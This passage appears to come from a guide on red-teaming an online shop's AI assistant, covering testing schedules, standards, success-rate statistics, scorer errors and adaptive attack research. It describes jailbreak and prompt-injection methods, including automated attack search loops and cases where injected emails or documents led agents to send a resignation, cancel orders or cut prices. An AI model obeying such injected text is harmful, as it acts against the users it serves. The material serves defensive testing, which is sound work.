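| Yearly | Outside testers attack the whole system, including the website and database | An address on the server accepts requests without a login |

The cheap tiers cannot replace the expensive ones because comparing files never finds a new jailbreak, however often the program runs. The expensive tiers are equally poor at catching an intruder who edits the prompt and restores it two days later.

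In the quarterly and yearly exercises, testers divide the system into parts, attack each part in turn and then evaluate the whole. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes this approach for systems already in use and compares it to a security audit. It also describes exercises limited to one threat or attack method, which would suit a test prompted by news.

The shop also runs tests outside this schedule. Before a new prompt, model or tool goes live, it runs the stored attacks and any others that the change makes relevant. When somebody publishes an attack, an employee checks the component inventory to see whether it could affect the shop and, if so, tries it that day and adds it to the weekly run. A shop whose assistant only answers questions about opening hours, with no tools or access to orders, could run fewer deep exercises because an attacker would gain little from it.

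### What official texts require and advise

Few official texts name an interval, and most are voluntary. In its non-binding guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends repeating red teaming "periodically" and "as necessary", but defines neither term. It is more specific about the events that should prompt a repeat: new threats, unexpected problems, added or altered security measures, further training of the model and changes to the system prompt. It also lists drift, meaning that the data or the outside world has moved away from what the model learned.

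ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), the European standard that also requires the component inventory, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The difference matters here, because most of the firm requirements concern the time before use:

- Developers shall security-test every model, application and system they release, and system operators shall test before deployment.
- Developers and operators shall rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use, so a provider's own results are not enough.
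- Developers and operators shall review threats and risks whenever somebody introduces or updates a setting or configuration option. This is a duty to analyse the risk and does not necessarily mean running attacks.
- Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again.
- Developers and operators should monitor performance over time for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security.

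The ETSI standard sets no fixed interval between tests, though it recommends that developers suggest a review frequency in their documentation. An operator could therefore meet every mandatory testing requirement without attacking an unchanged system again after launch. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Publishing a standard nationally does not make it law, and Estonia's standards catalogue lists no directive or regulation linked to this one. A customer can still make it binding by writing it into a contract.

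The UK Government guide accompanies a voluntary code with closely matching provisions and is more concrete. It recommends "periodic penetration testing", in which testers try to break into a system. In its chatbot example, a company extends its existing yearly test to cover threats specific to language models, such as prompt injections in uploaded PDF files. The guide does not set yearly testing as a general rule.

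The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its testing rules for AI systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk, such as systems for recruitment or credit scoring. An assistant that looks up furniture orders would probably fall outside this class. The European Commission's *Article 9* page says providers must test high-risk systems during development as appropriate, and always before selling them or putting them into service. The article also requires a risk management process throughout the system's life, with "regular systematic review and updating", but sets no fixed interval. Under Article 43, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

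The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. The code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would come under these obligations, so they could apply to the shop's model provider but not to the shop itself.

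Companies that sign the code commit to running lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, which may be dates, stages of development or changes in what the model can access. They also commit to reassessing their overall safety framework at least every 12 months. They must update their report on a model, and repeat the full risk assessment, when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. The code's examples include new tools, serious incidents involving a similar model, and developments that undermine earlier evaluations. If a company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the update and the assessment before it puts the changed version on the market.

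A signatory also updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It may skip that update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools or other resources have not changed. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the evidence that unchanged systems become less secure. The duty to respond to new developments partly compensates for the exemption but, like any trigger based on news, it works only if the signatory hears of them.

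In the United States, NIST has not finished its main document on the subject. It published the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as a preliminary draft in December 2025, then held a workshop on it in January 2026 and further sessions in April and May. The project page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), lists the comments as still under review. Farmer and Abutouq's *Cyber AI Profiles*, a law firm's summary of the draft, says organisations should revisit their risk assessments "with more frequency" as threats and systems change. NIST is also still adapting its general catalogue of security controls for AI systems. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is complete. The framework is voluntary and advises testing AI systems before deployment and regularly in operation, but does not define "regularly".

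Private bodies are more willing to give specific intervals. Microsoft says it is reasonable to start with red teaming every three months for high-risk agents and every six months for lower-risk ones, with extra tests after a significant change such as a model upgrade or a new tool connection. It bases the interval on how often an agent changes as well as on its risk. Microsoft gives no calculation or data to support these figures, and the same guidance promotes its own product for scheduling the tests. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires certified companies to repeat the technical testing at least every three months. Neither the guidance nor the standard is law, though a company that wants AIUC-1 certification has to accept its terms.

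A quarter is a convenient business interval and a defensible starting point for deep exercises, though not for the cheaper checks.

### The objection that calendar testing becomes a formality

Many engineers distrust tests run on a fixed schedule. Once a certificate or a manager's target depends on a quarterly test, the people responsible have a reason to make sure the system passes. They can choose attacks that it already resists, limit the testers to the chat window, or delay a risky change until the week after. The organisation would then have four clean reports a year but know little about its security. These engineers would rather spend the money on testing after changes and following security news, since both respond to actual events.

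The objection is correct that such a test has little value. If a quarterly test has only a 5% chance of finding a given flaw, the mean delay in finding it is 1,755 days, or nearly five years. Monthly tests of the same quality would still take more than a year and a half on average.

Fixed test dates are still useful, however, because system changes and news of attack methods prompt a test only if somebody notices them and decides that they matter. A busy team can decide every time that they don't. A fixed date removes that decision, and it is the only one of the three triggers that works when an intruder has hidden a change or an attacker has kept a method secret.

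The better remedy is to make the scheduled test harder to pass by routine. The shop can require every deep exercise to include attacks it has never run, let the testers choose the targets, and change the testers from time to time. ETSI recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the AI system. Using them also takes the choice of attacks away from the people who want a clean result. Besides whether the system passed, managers can ask what the testers tried and how many planted flaws they found. These measures don't remove the incentive to look good, but a team that has to report finding three of ten planted flaws will struggle to present the exercise as proof that the assistant is secure.

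## Repeating known attacks and reading the results

The furniture shop can easily automate its weekly run of stored attacks, but deciding whether October's results differ from June's is harder because the model's answers are partly random and the scoring program makes mistakes.

### What a stored attack set contains

In *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), testers sort the successful attacks from red teaming and add some of them to the set as regression tests. The shop should also keep attacks that failed, such as the shopkeeper story.

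Repeating an attack takes more than its text. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, list what another researcher would need in order to check and repeat a test. Adapted to the shop, a record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | Obtain a discount code |
| Input | The full shopkeeper story, with every later message if the attack takes several turns |
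| Entry point | Chat window, logged in as a test customer |
| Settings | Approved version, model name, and temperature (the setting for how randomly the model picks tokens) |
| Attempts | Ten, each in a new conversation, without stopping at the first success |
| Scoring rule | Success if the reply contains a planted code, ignoring spaces and capitals |
| Results | Every reply, score and failed connection; 0 of 10 in June |

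Nguyen and colleagues also recommend a matched baseline: trying the plain request as many times as the attack. If "give me a discount code" works as often as the shopkeeper story, the story adds nothing, and the assistant has the more basic problem of giving out codes in response to a plain request.

In *The Great Pretender*, Qualcomm researchers Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) complain that many published jailbreaks work once and then fail. They propose storing an attack only if it succeeds on every one of several tries, up to ten in their experiments. That suits researchers comparing attack methods, but it would make an operator discard real threats. A customer can paste the same message 20 times, and an attack that works in 10% of tries has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. The shop should repeat each new attack to measure its success rate, and keep even the unreliable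 ones.

### Running the set without harming customers

The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes tests on the live system from tests in a staging environment, a copy that runs under similar conditions. A mistake in staging harms nobody, but the live system may have faults that the copy lacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters against jailbreaks, reports that infrastructure bugs created working jailbreaks during development and that a configuration error can defeat even a perfect filter. Microsoft advises testing an application through its production interface as much as possible.

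The shop can therefore do its large runs in staging, with the refund tool connected to a fake payment service, and a smaller run on the live website with these precautions:

- The program uses invented customers and orders, and the only discount codes within its reach are planted ones that the checkout rejects.
- Any refund goes to an account that the shop owns.
- Prompt injections go into emails attached to test orders, never into help pages that the assistant might retrieve for a real customer.
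- The program sends its messages slowly, at a quiet hour, and deletes the test emails and orders afterwards.
- The employees who watch for attacks know which accounts are tests, but leave the alarms on.

The provider of a hosted model may mistake the test for abuse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated scorers, left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful requests often got accounts suspended. A suspension would take the shop's assistant offline, so the shop should ask the provider's permission and test from a separate account with the same configuration.

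### Why one attempt proves little

If an attack works in 1% of tries, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten tries, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. For this reason, the Japan AI Safety Institute tells testers to set the number of tries and the criteria for success in advance.

The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on an attack's success rate when every try fails. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, the test would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/n when n is reasonably large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes this "rule of three" from medical statistics and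 applies it to attacks on AI models.

| Tries, all of which failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So one failed try is compatible with an attack that works 95% of the time. Even 300 failures in a row are compatible with a 1% success rate, and if 300 people copy an attack with that rate from a forum, at least one of them will probably get a discount code.

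Kaur still considers such tests useful for ruling out frequent failures, though they are poor at ruling out rare ones. The number of tries needed is easy to calculate in advance. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 tries with no successful attack, a 0.1% rate takes 2,995 and a 0.01% rate takes 29,956. If one success in ten thousand would be a disaster, the shop should put the limit in the refund tool's code rather than rely on sampling the model's behaviour.

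A clean result may also mean that the test is broken. The attacking program might be logged out, or the planted codes might never have reached the assistant. Kaur recommends a positive control, a system with a known weakness on which the same attacks should work. The shop could use a staging copy whose system prompt lacks the rule about discount codes. If the attacks fail there too, their failure on the real assistant isn't evidence that it is secure.

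When some attempts succeed, the result needs a range. One success in 50 tries is a rate of 2%, but the data are compatible with anything from about 0.4% to 10.5%. This is the 95% Wilson interval, which for an observed rate r in n tries runs between

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, uses this formula because the simpler textbook one, r ± z√(r(1 − r)/n), works badly near 0% and 100%. In this case, the simpler formula would give a lower limit of −1.9%. Many evaluators give no adequate range, according to NIST's *New Report*, which announces the agency's guide to statistics for AI evaluation.

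### Telling one round from another

Suppose 2% of attempts succeeded in June and 5% in October. The assistant may have become weaker, or the testers may have been unlucky. To decide how many attempts they need, testers choose two probabilities beforehand. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of noticing a real change of the stated size. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number of attempts per round is approximately

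n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For rates of 2% and 5%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009, or about 585 attempts in each round. With 200 attempts per round, the shop would have about a 37% chance of noticing the change.

| Rates to tell apart | Attempts per round |
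| --- | --- |
| 2% and 10% | 135 |
| 2% and 5% | 585 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,315 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,670 |

These numbers assume independent attempts, and stored attacks seldom are. Testers tend to write one story and then reword it many times, so if the assistant resists one version it will probably resist the others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each idea and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In Kaur's example, with 25 versions of each idea and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The shop would then need about 1,990 attempts per round instead of 585. Likewise, 300 clean attempts would be worth only about 88 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from 1% to roughly 3.4%. (Kaur calls this substitution a rough approximation and recommends a model of the dependence where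 the effect is large.)

Testers can easily lose track of what counts as an attempt. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, reported harmful responses to four of 328 test prompts. But the testers had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and Kaur points out that the card doesn't give the number of those that were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the rate per response, which matters more to users than the rate per prompt. When an attacker revises each message after seeing the last reply, a hundred messages count as one trial, because each depends on the one before.

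The shop might use its 600 attempts to try each of 60 attacks ten times. It can then compare each attack with its own earlier result, so differences in difficulty between attacks don't blur the comparison. But ten tries are too few to say much about any single attack, and 60 separate comparisons at 5% significance could produce up to three false alarms on average when nothing has changed. If an attack seems to have become more successful, the testers should run it a few hundred more times before drawing conclusions.

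None of this arithmetic is necessary to show that an attack can work. A single improper refund in the payment records proves it.

### How scoring errors change the result

The shop can often score an attack without judging any text, by checking whether money left the account or whether the reply contains a planted code. Searching for the exact code also avoids counting codes that the model made up. But if the attack is meant to make the assistant insult a customer or give dangerous advice about a gas heater, a person or another model has to judge the reply. With hundreds of replies a week, the shop usually uses a model.

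The October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much the measured success rate depends on the scorer. They sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, 100 times each to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. They counted a request as successful if the scorer accepted any of its 100 answers. A keyword check, which accepts any answer without a stock refusal phrase, gave a success rate of 100%. A trained classifier gave 80%. Qwen3-30B, a larger model that also judged whether the answer was specific and convincing, gave 50%. One author's informal reading put the rate at about 42%.

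Many of the answers that passed the keyword check were useless, and some were incoherent. The difference was larger still for attacks that translate a request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Across three models, these attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the keyword check and 2.7% according to the Qwen3 scorer. The researchers looked at the final answers from one of the models and found that 31 of the 50 merely translated the request back into English.

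The 50% still deserves attention because repetition alone got harmful answers out of a model that had seemed to refuse everything. When the researchers made the same requests once each, none succeeded on Llama 2 under any of the three scorers. The exact figure is uncertain because nobody had validated the Qwen3 scorer for this purpose and the researchers did not repeat the experiment. The models were also small and old.

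Repeating an attack also gives the scorer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, and testers count an attack as successful if any of 50 tries is flagged. Then 39.5% of completely ineffective attacks will appear to work.

A scorer's precision is the share of the answers it flags that are successful attacks, and its recall is the share of successful attacks that it flags. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared scorers with human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it missed few successful attacks but raised some false alarms. Three general-purpose models were generally more precise, at 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Using the model with the lowest recall would have made almost any system look secure,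 because it missed 94% of the successful attacks.

If a scorer flags a share t of real successes and a share f of failures, the rate it reports is

reported rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

With a true rate of 1%, t = 0.9 and f = 0.03, the reported rate is 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate. Testers who know t and f can calculate the true rate as (reported rate − f) / (t − f), but both values can change with the system under test. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally vulnerable, at 50%, and the scorer is right 80% of the time on both. The reported rates are 60% and 46% because the scorer makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems' answers. If the shop switches to a model with a chattier style, the reported rate could therefore change even if the true rate stays the same.

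*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that changes of attack, model and topic can make automated scorers little more accurate than chance. This overstates the problem for a normal test, because the human labellers saw only answers that another automated scorer had already flagged. That left out the easy refusals that make up most of a normal test. Still, the result shows that a scorer's published accuracy may not hold for the doubtful cases, which determine the measured attack success rate.

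A model used as a scorer also has a temperature, and at high settings it can give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis and colleagues measured the success of one attack by requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row. The success rate was 86% with the scorer's temperature at 0 and 32% at 1. Fixing the temperature at 0 removes most of this variation, but the scorer can still be wrong, so people need to check a sample of its verdicts in each round. For *Breaking the Assumptions*, three people checked a subset independently and settled disagreements by majority vote. The sample should include answers that the scorer passed as harmless, so that people can find harmful ones it missed.

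### One attack under several settings

Many attacks have adjustable settings, such as the persuasion technique or the number of follow-up messages. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, May 2026) argues that testers should report results across these settings, not only for the best one. The paper tested PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites a request after each refusal, with three persuasion styles and one to three rounds of rewriting. Against the open model Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 69 of 100 requests, but at least one setting succeeded on 88. The average success rate across all nine settings was about 40%.

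Maple and colleagues also tested an attack that teaches the model a cipher and then sends the request in it. Against Mistral-7B, the best of its 36 settings succeeded on 81% of requests. Union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded, was 100%. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting succeeded on 17% of requests and union coverage was 43%. The paper's second measure of the settings, (best − average) / best, is a measure of how untypical the best one is. For Mistral-7B it was 0.80, because the average setting succeeded on only 16% of requests.

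Maple and colleagues rightly point out that the best setting alone doesn't show everything an attacker can do, because an attacker can try several settings and different ones succeed on different requests. But using 36 settings also means making 36 tries. The researchers ran each cipher setting once per request and didn't run the best one 36 times for comparison, so some of the rise from 81% to 100% may come from repetition, or from scoring errors that accumulate over the tries.

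The shop should store several versions of a successful attack and record the result of each. It should use the same versions in every round it compares, because adding versions raises union coverage even if the assistant hasn't changed.

### Three Claude models, two attackers

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, shows how a comparison between rounds can go wrong even with a very large sample. Franco attacked three of Anthropic's models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. An attacking model rephrased each request once in persuasive terms and, separately, searched through a branching set of rewordings, guided by the replies.

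| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round | First | First | Second, months later |
| Attacking model | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Confirmed successes in 15,652 attempts | 902 | 426 | 1,282 |
| Success rate (four of five judges) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success rate if one judge is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Success rate if all five must agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
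| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Both attacking models had been altered so that they would not refuse the work. During the attack, a quick scorer flagged apparent successes. Five models from different companies then judged each flagged reply, and Franco counted it only if at least four found it harmful, so that no single judge could decide the result. The judges varied widely in strictness. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the replies it saw in the whole study, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. Since Gemini confirmed so few, most confirmations must have needed all four of the other judges.

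Franco kept every verdict, so anyone can recalculate the rates under a different rule. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Fable 5.1 has the highest rate if at least three judges must agree, but Opus 4.8 has the highest if one or two are enough. The panel was never given the replies that the quick scorer had missed, so all the rates are probably too low.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is mostly sound because it used the same requests, attacker and judges for both models. However, part of Fable 5's advantage comes from how often it returned nothing. Among attempts that got a reply, the branching search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5. An operator may be happy with empty replies, but should check whether they are refusals or failed connections.

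The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is weaker because the attacker changed between the rounds. The rate tripled, from 2.72% to 8.19%. If the attempts were independent, chance would shift each rate by less than half a percentage point either way, which is too little to explain the increase. But the newer attacker may write better attacks, and running more attempts would not reveal this, because it would only measure the combined effect of model and attacker more precisely.

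Franco argues that the attacker explains only part of the rise. Franco's first reason is that a better attacker should help about equally with both methods, but success by persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, while success by search rose only from 5.02% to 8.75%. This assumption is doubtful because persuasion gives the attacker one chance to write a convincing message, so writing skill may matter more there than in a search that can recover from bad attempts. Franco also says that the gap between the two models under the search disappears among attempts that drew a reply, but the study's table gives 9.7% and 12.1% for those attempts.

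A better argument is that the search succeeded less often on Fable 5.1 for requests that endanger children (5.5% against 10.2%). A stronger attacker alone would not explain this, so it shows that the models differ on that topic, though not that Fable 5.1 is weaker overall.

The quick scorer for the search also changed. The panel confirmed 59.9% of the replies that the old scorer flagged for Fable 5 and 93.8% of those that the new one flagged for Fable 5.1. The new scorer may have flagged only the clearest cases and missed others, which would make Fable 5.1 look safer than it is. The changes to the attacker and the scorer could therefore have pushed the result in opposite directions. Franco considers the direction of the difference defensible but its size uncertain, and notes that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker, which nobody has done, would settle the matter.

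### A fixed attacker for trends and a current one for risk

That missing run suggests a general rule. To follow a trend, testers should keep the attacker, the scorer and the number of tries fixed from one round to the next. To find out how vulnerable the system is today, they should run a current attacker beside the fixed one. Suppose the shop's fixed attacker succeeded in 3% of attempts in June:

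| Fixed attacker in October | Current attacker in October | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 3% | No sign of change in the assistant, and the newer attacker is no better |
| 3% | 8% | No sign of change in the assistant, but attackers have improved |
| 8% | 8% | The assistant has become weaker |

Distinguishing a rate of 3% from one of 8% takes about 320 attempts in each run. With only the current attacker, the shop would have seen 3% in June and 8% in October in both of the last two cases, so it couldn't have known whether to look for a change in its own system or for a better defence. With only the fixed attacker, it would have missed the improvement in attacks.

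The fixed attacker and scorer should be models whose files the shop can keep, because a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model. If the scorer has to change, the shop can apply the new one to the saved replies from earlier rounds and recalculate the old rates. It can't do the same with a new attacker, because the earlier versions of the assistant never received the new attacker's messages. Before retiring an attacker, the shop should run the old and new ones against the same version of the assistant for at least one round, to measure how much the change of attacker affects the results.

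A fixed set of attacks also becomes easier to pass. Developers who see the same 60 attacks every week will write filters that block those 60, and the success rate will fall even if a slightly different wording still works. *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns of this overfitting and recommends regular human red teaming alongside automated tests. The shop can also hide a third of the stored attacks from its developers. If the success rate falls for the attacks they know and stays the same for the hidden ones, the filters are overfitted to the known attacks.

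## Searching for attacks that the stored tests do not contain

Even the stored attacks that the shop hides from its developers are old. As the shop fixes the weaknesses they expose, attackers drop the methods that no longer work and look for others. After a year, a weekly run in which no stored attack succeeds mostly confirms that the shop has fixed last year's problems, although it looks more reassuring than the first run did.

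*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PIGuard, a filter built to catch prompt injections, on an assistant running GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack tried from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. But when a program could rewrite its attacks after learning whether each had worked, 28% succeeded.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each one (*The Attacker Moves Second*). In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

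| Kind of defence | Examples | Result of the adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra wording in the prompt, such as marks around outside text or a repeat of the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
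| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 95% for MELON |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the reported rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON treats the outside text as the cause. The attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacking program had no information about this check, and 95% of the time when it had a description of the check.

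Nasr and colleagues blame the common evaluation habits of reusing a fixed list of old attacks and running a general-purpose attack program on a small budget without adapting it to the defence.

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks and chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence. They also set no tight limit on computing power, and when attacking the filters, their program had access to the filter's confidence score, which a customer of the shop would not have. A 96% success rate therefore shows that a well-equipped attacker can break the defence, but it is weak evidence of how likely a stranger's first email is to succeed.

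### How the search works

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as one loop with four steps. Suppose a tester wants an email to trigger an improper refund in a staging copy of the shop's assistant:

1. **Propose.** The tester or an attacking program writes several candidate emails.
2. **Score.** The assistant reads each one, and the email earns points for how close it came. An email that the assistant merely summarises gets nothing, one that makes it open the refund tool gets some points, and one that makes it pay gets full marks.
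3. **Select.** The best few candidates survive.
4. **Update.** The tester changes the approach in light of what worked, and the loop starts again until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

Partial scores can guide the search when every early attempt fails, but they can also misdirect it. In one of the 2025 experiments, the attacking program learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, although this achieved nothing. The shop should therefore confirm each apparent success in the payment records.

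The four kinds of search differ mainly in how they propose attacks and update their search. Gradient methods need access to the model's weights, which they use to calculate which token changes would make the attacker's desired answer more likely. Nasr and colleagues found these methods unreliable and used them against only one defence. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model earns a reward for a good score, and training adjusts its weights to favour what worked. The researchers gave the attacking model five attempts per session and 32 sessions for each example. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate attacks and has a language model rewrite them. It keeps good candidates of different lengths and styles so the pool doesn't fill with near-copies of one idea.

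The fourth kind of search uses people. More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, and between them they beat every challenge. In the subset of scenarios where the researchers could compare people with evolutionary search, people succeeded in all of them and evolutionary search succeeded in 69%. This compares a crowd with one program, so it doesn't show that a single human tester would have done better.

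### What later searches have found

Later work has made automated search cheaper and more effective. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) confirmed that gradient methods are weak. Against a small open model, a gradient attack succeeded 24.1% of the time, while a search that needed only the model's replies succeeded 45.2% of the time. Attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, so the shop should search against its own assistant rather than a cheap substitute. Hofer and colleagues also found that some models refuse to write attacks, so a search can appear to fail for a reason unrelated to the target.

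Ma and colleagues found that injected instructions succeed much more often when the user's request is vague, such as asking an assistant to do whatever an email says, than when the user specifies the action. A search that uses only precise requests could miss attacks that succeed with vague ones.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) replaced the single attacking model with 16 copies in eight teams. Each copy could test 20 candidate attacks, read a list of the best attacks so far and leave notes for the others. The researchers tried this on 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which a target model resisted every attempt.

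| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

A tester with only the weaker attacker and 150 attempts would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect result, but the stronger attacker broke it in 34 of the 100 scenarios. A report of an unsuccessful search should therefore name the attacking model and the number of attempts.

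Letting the stronger attacker save strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios also reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance from 35% to 5%. The shop can similarly give each new search a summary of the ideas behind earlier successful attacks.

These results probably overstate the danger to a finished product. The attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor, so the models' training to refuse harmful actions helped them little. Google's additional defences around the Gemini models were also switched off. In a separate test with those defences on, a different attacking model succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with at most 25 attempts at each.

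### OpenAI's automated attackers

In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. Fortune (2025) reports that security researchers soon showed how a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate it.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company searches for such attacks with an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. Before settling on an attack, the model sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model can then revise the draft and resubmit it several times.

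OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outsiders, which gives its own attacker an advantage. Kurakin and colleagues measured a similar effect on Google's models. Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 73% to 61% when the attacker could read the model's reasoning.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says its attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. One new class of attacks led the company to release a retrained model with stronger safeguards around it. But OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it had helped.

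OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, reports figures for a successor that the company trained against several defending models at once. The defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks, so the attacker had to keep finding new methods. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, compared with 13% for human testers. After practising in a simulation, it also attacked an AI agent that managed a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

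In the accompanying paper, *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) caution that people may still find scenarios or types of attack that the model misses. GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks that seek harmful content. Their experiment also helps explain GPT-Red's advantage. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human testers when it had to write an attack without trying it out, but did much better when it could query the target and revise. The shop can't use GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps internal, but it can let any suitable attacking model query a staging copy and revise its attacks in the same way.

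After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, the stored human attacks from the competition all failed against it, although the scorer wrongly counted one as a success. New attacks that GPT-Red wrote for the same kind of scenario had a success rate below 4%. That is a large improvement on earlier models, but testing with only the stored attacks would have found no remaining weakness.

### Programs, specialists, competitions and bounties

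People found more attacks than programs did in the 2025 study, but GPT-Red did better than people in 2026. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human testing may be close to its limit, because recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on less than 1% of attacks from the Gray Swan competition. Those tests replayed attacks that people had written for other models, so they don't show how the same people would do against the new models with time to adapt.

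The cost of automated search varies widely. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that it used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. At an assumed $1 per GPU hour, that would cost over $700,000. A small operator can start with a few dozen attempts per scenario.

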